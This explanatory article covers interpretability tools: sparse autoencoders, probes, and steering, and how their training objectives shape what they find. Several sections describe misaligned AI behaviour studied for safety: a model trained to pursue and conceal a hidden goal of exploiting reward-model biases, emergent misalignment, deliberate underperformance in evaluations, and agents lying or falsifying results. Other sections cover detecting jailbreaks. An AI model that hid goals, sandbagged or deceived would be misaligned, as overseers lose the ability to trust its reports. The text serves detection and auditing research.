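# Training interpretability tools on downstream effects instead of faithful reconstruction

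## What an interpretability tool can be trained to do

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. A large language model has billions of parameters, numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person, and its developers can run it without knowing how it reaches an answer. Researchers have therefore built tools to examine the network under study, called the subject model. Many of these tools are themselves small neural networks or statistical models that must be trained. Training means adjusting parameters step by step to lower a score, called the loss, and the choice of loss largely determines what the tool finds. A tool trained to copy the subject model's internal state accurately picks out whatever is large in that state, which can be quite different from what the output depends on. A loss that rewards leaving the subject model's output unchanged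 leads the tool to pick out what the output depends on.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises that vector, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each activation has 768 entries. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

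Reading an activation entry by entry rarely works, because a single entry can respond to several unrelated things. In some layers the entries are called neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), which treats a feature, roughly a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of these directions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important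 ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This packing is called superposition. It causes interference because the directions overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference stays low when features are rare, since they are seldom active at the same time. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field, leaves open whether the hypothesis is true or only useful.

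If activations represent more features than they have entries, a method that returns at most one direction per entry cannot find them all. Researchers therefore learn a dictionary, which is a list of more directions than the activation has entries, with a rule for writing each activation as a sum of a few of them. The sum uses only a few directions because recovering 46,080 coefficients from 768 numbers has no unique answer in general, but it can have one if nearly all the coefficients are zero.

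The commonest way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list f of feature strengths. The decoder builds an approximation x̂ from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

E and D are matrices, e and d are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. The loss has two terms:

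loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE without the penalty could reproduce its input without separating it into distinct features. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

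Two numbers commonly describe the result. L0 is the count of features with non-zero strength, averaged over tokens. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, aimed for an L0 of 80 or 160 with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The fraction of variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the error of a trivial rival that always guesses the average activation:

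fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is that average. A perfect copy scores 1, and always predicting x̄ scores 0. But as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, an SAE of unlimited size could give every activation its own feature, reaching an L0 of 1 with perfect reconstruction while explaining nothing. Variance explained also leaves out how reconstruction errors affect the model's later computation, as He and colleagues note.

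### Changing a model's internals

Researchers learn what an activation does by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting it to zero. Patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. Steering shifts the activation along a chosen direction while the model generates text, to bring out a behaviour such as refusing requests.

Lincroft and colleagues explain patching with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the second as a baseline, and then runs the second again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.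 *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among the technique's other names.

A change in the most likely token is a coarse measure, so most work compares whole distributions with the KL divergence. For an original distribution p and an altered one q, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p·ln(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model originally gives "Paris" 90% and "Rome" 10%, and after some change gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The order of p and q matters, since swapping them gives about 0.51.

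### A dictionary with room for one direction

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still change the model's output a lot. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first is always +10 or −10 and the second is always +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, so their variances are 100 and 1. The output depends only on the second number. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Rome" 10% when that number is +1, and the reverse when it is −1. If it were 0, each would get 50%.

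Suppose we fit a dictionary with a single direction and, for simplicity, let its coefficient take either sign. (An SAE with a ReLU would need one direction for each sign.) If the direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, the fraction of variance explained is (100·cos²θ + sin²θ)/101. This is highest at θ = 0, where the dictionary keeps the first number, discards the second, and explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. If we put this reconstruction back into the model, the second number is zero on every prompt, so the model answers fifty-fifty whatever the input, at a KL divergence of 0.37 each time. At θ = 90°, the dictionary explains only 1% of the variance, but the model's output is unchanged.

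The example does not depend on its particular numbers. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) restates an old result: for any distribution of data, a linear autoencoder with one direction and a squared-error loss settles on the direction of greatest variance. Real models contain directions somewhat like the first number in the example. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found one in GPT-2 small. An SAE trained on reconstruction copied it faithfully, but replacing its value with one from other text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01. The resemblance is loose because extreme values at the first token of each text dominate that direction, and the replacement did not change the first token.

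The conflict in the example disappears if the dictionary has room for two directions, and real dictionaries hold tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues grant that if activations were made up of a small, fixed set of true features, an SAE trained on reconstruction would find them all. They doubt that this happens in practice, because a larger dictionary tends to split one feature into many narrower ones, and capacity used for fine distinctions that don't affect the output is unavailable for features that do.

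Training on downstream effects can also discard information that matters. Suppose the first number in the example does affect the output, but only after a rare phrase that is missing from the tool's training text. A loss based only on the output for that text wouldn't reward the tool for keeping the number, whereas a reconstruction loss would, simply because the number is large.

### Five training objectives

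A reconstruction objective rewards recovering the original activation. The SAE loss above is the standard example, and it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the layer under study. Bricken and colleagues' training ignored how features affect the output, so they could examine those effects afterwards as a check on the features.

An output-preserving objective, often called end-to-end, makes that check part of training. The reconstruction x̂ replaces x, the subject model runs on from there with its parameters frozen, and the loss is the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the original one. SAEs trained this way keep their sparsity penalty. Braun and colleagues, who trained such SAEs, considered the objection from Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They answered that an explanation accounting for more of a network's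 performance is the better explanation anyway. That is a fair defense of the score, but it does not resolve their other concern, that the altered activations might produce the right output through computations in the later layers that the model does not normally use.

With an intervention-based objective, the training procedure removes part of the subject model's internals, or swaps it for the same part from another input, and computes the loss on the downstream effects. Output-preserving training also makes a substitution, but always with an approximation of the whole activation. Sharkey and colleagues describe an intervention-based method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small set of directions that carries one chosen variable, and its training signal comes from interventions on that variable. If the variable is the city, swapping the activation's components along the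 right directions between the Eiffel Tower prompt and the Colosseum prompt should swap the answers.

A task-supervised objective uses labeled data. For example, researchers might label texts as honest or deceptive and record the subject model's activations on them. A linear probe then learns a weight for each entry of the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The weights form a direction, so a probe is much like a single dictionary feature, except that a person named the concept first. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe therefore finds only concepts that someone was already looking for and could define well enough to label.

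The last kind, a behaviour-prediction objective, rewards a tool for answering questions about the subject model, or for predicting the text that follows, from activations alone. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions in ordinary language from that list alone. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are language models that take activations as part of their input. Their training data includes yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, questions about how a model will behave under hidden instructions (to act like a pirate, for example), and the task of predicting the text around a token. Such a tool can sometimes score well by text inversion, which means recovering the input from the activations and answering from that, without detecting anything the subject model computed from it.

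Only output-preserving and intervention-based training alter the subject model's computation. The other three objectives fit a tool to activations, labels and text while the subject model runs normally, so the tool learns correlations. Training on downstream effects is therefore not always causal, though people often confuse the two. A behaviour-prediction tool, for example, trains on the model's later text, which is downstream of the activations, but the training doesn't test whether changing an activation changes that text.

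Suppose the numbers in the two-number example always have the same sign. A probe or a behaviour-prediction tool can then predict "Paris" perfectly from the first number, even though that number has no effect on the output. Patching reveals the mistake, because swapping the first number between prompts does nothing, while swapping the second reverses the answer. An output-preserving SAE is only partly protected from this mistake. Its decoder must write the second number correctly to preserve the output, but its encoder can still read the first number instead of the second.

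*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are associations (does A go along with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. If activations at some layer predict refusals, this shows that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows an effect under the conditions tested, but it does not identify the refusal mechanism or show how it would hold up against new attacks. This second limit also applies to tools trained on interventions.

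Researchers can test a tool differently from how they trained it. For example, they can train a probe on labels alone and then steer with its direction. Karvonen and colleagues test SAEs, regardless of the loss used to train them, by substituting x̂ for x in the running model and placing the model's prediction loss on a scale from 0 (activation set to zero) to 1 (original activation). The five kinds also overlap. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an online essay, proposes predicting the results of interventions as a training task. An assistant trained that way would learn from causal evidence, though it would still only make predictions.

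### Detecting deception and auditing for hidden goals

Developers currently judge a model's safety mostly by its answers. Sharkey and colleagues note that such tests can miss a model that deceives its users or deliberately underperforms during evaluation. Evidence from inside the model might reveal problems that its answers don't show, and two uses of this evidence recur in the research.

Detecting deception means deciding whether the model is being deceptive in a particular response. Because this target is specified in advance, researchers can collect and label examples, train a detector on some of them, and use the rest to count how many deceptive responses it catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags. A signal that only correlates with deception may be good enough. Sharkey and colleagues observe that it may be hard to separate features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms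 that produce it, but that a detector flagging both would still help to catch those mechanisms. Such a detector can raise false alarms, for instance when the model summarises a novel about a swindler. A detector can also learn to rely on incidental patterns in its training examples, so a fair test needs examples that differ from them in kind.

An investigator auditing a model for hidden goals often doesn't know what aim or habit the model may have picked up in training, and so can't label examples of it. To measure progress on this problem, researchers stage auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a behaviour or goal into a model and an investigator who has not been told what it is tries to find it. A tool that proposes candidates helps with this search. An SAE's dictionary offers thousands of features to look through, but it is useful only if one of them fits. Sharkey and colleagues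 cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

Tools that answer questions can also propose candidate hidden goals, since an investigator may ask them anything. But they were trained on questions whose answers somebody already had, and a hidden goal may not resemble any of those. Once an investigator has a candidate, they can state the suspected goal in words and use that description to collect labelled examples, train a probe, and patch or ablate the features involved to see whether the behaviour goes away.

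## Sparse autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations

An SAE trained on reconstruction is useful when investigators don't yet know what to look for. Training it requires only text to run through the subject model, not labels or a list of suspected behaviours, so its dictionary can contain concepts that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers can train it once and reuse it for new questions. It can also keep information that a loss based on the model's output would discard.

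Two investigations from 2025, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, applied such dictionaries to safety problems.

### The Marks et al. auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models. Developers train language models to score well on reward models, which are separate networks that score answers in place of human raters but have biases that people don't share.

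*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of the model's training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues held back the other five to test whether the model would exploit those too, which would show that it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

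Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that had its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. According to an account by the United Nations University, SAEs played a key part in the successes because they linked the model's odd behaviour to training documents about reward-model biases. An auditor could look up the training texts that most activated a feature seen during a strange answer and find the fictitious study.

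So the winning teams already had the answer in their files, and the SAE helped them find it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier tools had worked by leading auditors from the behaviour back to the misaligned training data. Outside a game, such data might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible for the behaviour. The SAE's own training text also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the fictitious study and failed with one trained on text that didn't. In their own later replay of the game, SAEs trained on general text gave no reliable advantage.

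A replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), gives slightly more hope for SAEs trained on general text. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same goal in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an SAE that other researchers had trained on the original model and ordinary chat data. One of the 20 features most active on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn also fired on the synthetic documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical writing, including chemistry, so a label based on its usual activity would have been a poor clue to the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game and don't know whether the feature would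 have helped a team win one.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each subject. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

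"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. The SAE had been trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, so its features weren't tailored to misalignment. The paper ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. It kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

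The most powerful of the ten features activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters likely to give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. A researcher collecting labelled examples to explain the effects of insecure code would probably not have thought to include sarcastic fan fiction.

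The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature's activation rose noticeably at 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways.

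Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easier problem than most audits, because they already knew the bad behaviour and had questions that reliably brought it out. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. But the steering step needs some behaviour to measure, and they don't know how it would work for a behaviour nobody has identified. The early warning similarly depends on someone knowing which of 2.1 million features to watch.

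### Good reconstruction without the right features

Both investigations depended on the dictionary containing a useful feature. SAE training relies on the assumption that a dictionary which reconstructs activations well from a few features at a time will contain the features the model uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the assumption on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation as a sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and L0.

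In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others, with frequencies from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common, because the SAEs were trained to reduce squared error. The most common 7% of features account for half of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can greatly reduce its average error by fitting those and roughly approximating the rest. This is discouraging for an auditor, since a hidden goal may show up in very little of the text used to train the SAE.

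Feature frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a dictionary direction close to only 3 of the 3,200 true features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows exactly 20 active features in each sample, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. The researchers think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions. A dictionary of the wrong directions can therefore reconstruct fairly well, even when the true features are recoverable.

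The artificial data may be harder for SAEs than real activations because it has more active features per dimension. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B typically used one for every 14. But the artificial data may also be easier in that its features occurred independently, since correlations between real features probably make them harder to separate.

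For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. One kind had decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had a random, fixed encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.) On Gemma-2-2B, the best handicapped SAE explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the ordinary one. It came even closer on three other common tests:

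- A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the handicapped SAE and 0.90 for the ordinary one.
- A classifier tried to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from a single feature. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
- The researchers edited features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Here the handicapped SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

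Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a given concept by chance, which partly explains the scores. But these figures overstate how well the handicapped SAEs do, because they take the best of the three kinds separately for each test. Across 30 comparisons on two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 for concept detection and 20 for editing. The third kind is also less random than it sounds and may have learned a good deal, because a direction can keep the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that point. Raising the requirement to 0.95 limits the similarity with such a feature to about 0.3, but the editing score fell only to 0.68.

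Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs", which seems right. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, but the features found in a particular investigation may still be meaningful. OpenAI's case for the toxic persona feature, for example, rests on how steering with it changed answers across several models.

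### Interpretability scores and steering

A feature with a clear description may still work poorly for steering a model's behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one at OpenAI, measured how interpretability relates to steering in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three open models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored the interpretability of each SAE with the description test above. To test steering, they amplified one feature at a time while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the feature's concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scores zero overall.

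Kendall's rank coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, which means that the two rankings agreed on roughly 65% of pairs. The coefficient is 1 if the more interpretable SAE of each pair is always better for steering, −1 if it is always worse, and near 0 if there is no relationship. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and had disappeared in those with around 500 or more active features. Interpretability is therefore some guide to steering performance, but the more interpretable of two SAEs is often the worse one for steering.

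### Why an active feature may do little when changed

Researchers usually choose features by when they activate, such as by picking those most active when the model shows some behaviour, and then try to alter the behaviour by changing those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example where this fails. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A method based on activations selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed that probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards for its contrast, but its cause applies more generally.

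Ablating a feature with strength z and direction d subtracts z·d from the activation. If F is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Turkish", then for small changes:

change in F ≈ −z (d · ∇F)

The gradient ∇F measures how quickly F rises as each entry of the activation increases. A score based on activations measures how z and F vary together across prompts, without using ∇F. In the earlier example of two numbers that always share a sign, the gradient for the first number is zero, however well it predicts the output. A different model that used only the first number could give the same outputs on every prompt. Any score computed only from the activations and outputs would then be the same for both models, although ablating the first number would have no effect in one and a large effect in the other. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally for any intervention that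 moves activations in a direction along which they don't vary across the observed prompts.

They then measured the problem in four model-SAE pairs. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. A linear probe fitted to the feature's activity was right in only 17 to 35%. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probe used only the last token. If a feature was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a miss.

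A dictionary direction can also match a real feature that the SAE fails to detect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny network with 22 known features and looked for dictionary directions parallel or opposite to them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches never fired when the real feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 never did. One cause is superposition. When the network stores two features as opposite directions, an SAE feature that fires for one stays at zero for the other because of the ReLU. That SAE feature can't be used to monitor the second feature, but steering along its direction with the sign reversed still works. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found close matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of those matches never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

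Even a feature that affects the output may not affect it the same way each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and recorded how the model's score for each possible next token changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Those linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly regular effects, though usually of several kinds. Those linked to operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as expected, since the affected token depends on which word the model was about to copy. Such a feature may describe the model's computation well but be no use for steering its output in a chosen direction.

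### Choosing features by their effects

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this and reply that researchers have been choosing the wrong features, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025. Their method amplifies a feature and checks whether the tokens most closely associated with it become more likely. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared it with their own method, which selects the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.13 without selection, 0.23 with Arad et al.'s method and 0.33 with Wang et al.'s, and the order was the same on the other two models. The relative gains are large, but the scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2. After selection, the coefficient linking interpretability to steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

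Researchers can also select features by using the gradient to predict each feature's effect on a chosen output. Guo and colleagues found that features selected this way had larger average effects when ablated on new prompts than features selected by correlation or by probe. The method needs only one backward pass per prompt to compute the gradient. The researcher must specify the output, such as the probability of a particular answer, which is easy for a known behaviour but harder in an open-ended audit. Selecting features by the change in confidence avoids this requirement, but a feature that strongly affects the next token may have nothing to do with safety.

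OpenAI's investigation had already combined the two kinds of evidence, using activations to narrow 2.1 million features to 1,000 and steering to narrow those to ten. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they made faster progress than with simpler methods. Repeating the search with a random dictionary of the same size would help show how much of that success came from the learned directions. The team's experience supports using SAEs to propose candidates, but for a concept researchers can already label, a probe is often at least as good.

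Selecting features by their effect can't supply a feature that the dictionary lacks, such as one for a rare pattern that reconstruction training missed while fitting common ones.

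## Probes and sparse autoencoders as detectors of harmful intent and deception

Researchers who can name a concept and collect labeled examples of it can fit a direction to those labels with a linear probe, rather than rely on an SAE's dictionary to contain the concept. This gives up the SAE's ability to find unexpected concepts, and experiments since 2025 have measured what detectors gain in return.

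### Dense and sparse probes

A linear probe turns an activation x into a probability p that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The weights w and the constant b are all that training adjusts. Each example has a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and the training objective is the logistic loss:

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

If the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 that an answer is deceptive, the loss is about 0.1 when the answer is deceptive and 2.3 when it is honest. Each training step shifts w in proportion to (y − p)x, so the examples that the probe gets most wrong have the most influence.

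A dense probe uses every entry of the activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues built sparse probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They ran the activation at each text's last token through an SAE, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic probe on those alone.

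Sparse probes looked promising because they use only a few interpretable features. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental patterns that come from how the training data was collected. A sparse probe should fit fewer of these patterns and therefore work better on new kinds of data.

Most tests of this idea report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

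### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's training to refuse. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests used one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play or a string of odd characters. The team also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking how many words a dangerous request contained.

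The generalisation test used another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with two jailbreaks that were absent from training and new harmless tasks such as repeating a text in capitals.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, and they did nearly as well on held-out prompts of the same kind but noticeably worse on the new kinds. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

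Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the AUROC fell by only 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because they had helped to clean the data. One of the best SAE features for separating the original datasets responded to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before training the probes, and a dense probe might otherwise have relied on them. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should win, because harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts and an SAE may represent misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones.

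This result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to deprioritise fundamental SAE research, as part of a shift towards judging interpretability by its practical uses. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

One task on which the dense probe was almost perfect leaves open whether SAEs help when probing is difficult. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five standard methods:

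- the dense logistic probe
- logistic regression on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network

For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

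The researchers then tested the probes under four harder conditions: as few as two training examples, one class as rare as 5%, up to half of the labels flipped, and different kinds of text in training and testing. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of them. In the last two, validation data would have been unreliable, so the researchers compared a dense probe directly with one SAE probe.

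The change of text, which they tried on eight datasets, is most relevant to the original hypothesis. In one dataset, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in another language. The probe's eight features included one for living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Removing all but the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the new sentences by only 0.024, so irrelevant features were a small part of the problem. The relevant feature also generalized poorly to the other language.

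### Concept detection and steering in AxBench

A direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering a model to produce it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks. Linear probes detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but steering with the same probes' weights scored an average of only 0.098 on the 0-to-2 scale described earlier. SAEs were not competitive on either task, and prompting the model to include the concept steered it best.

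The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering with it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. The ideal probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Steering along these weights changes both entries, even though the concept affects only the first.

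In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench understated how well SAEs can steer because it relied on automatic descriptions of their features. They instead matched features to topic tags that people had given to forum posts, and kept the best matches that also affected the model's output. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. The improvement depends on labelled data, and one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it can be trained without labels.

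Labels can also make SAE features useful against jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that selects features using attacks that wrap a request in a template. Steering with those features also worked against attacks that reword the request, and it outperformed dense steering on unseen attacks in every model tested. The DeepMind result therefore doesn't show that SAE features always generalise worse than dense directions.

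### Deception probes and false alarms

Harmful intent is usually visible in the user's words, but a model's lie may look exactly like an honest answer. This makes activations more attractive as evidence for detecting deception than for detecting harmful intent, but it also makes labels harder to get.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute later found an error in how the released code set the threshold (*Did you lie?*, 2026). With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

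When deception is rare, even a probe with a 1% false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught about 73% of them would also wrongly flag about 1,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when the false-positive rate must be very low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified results in the work of AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

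### Transfer between kinds of lie

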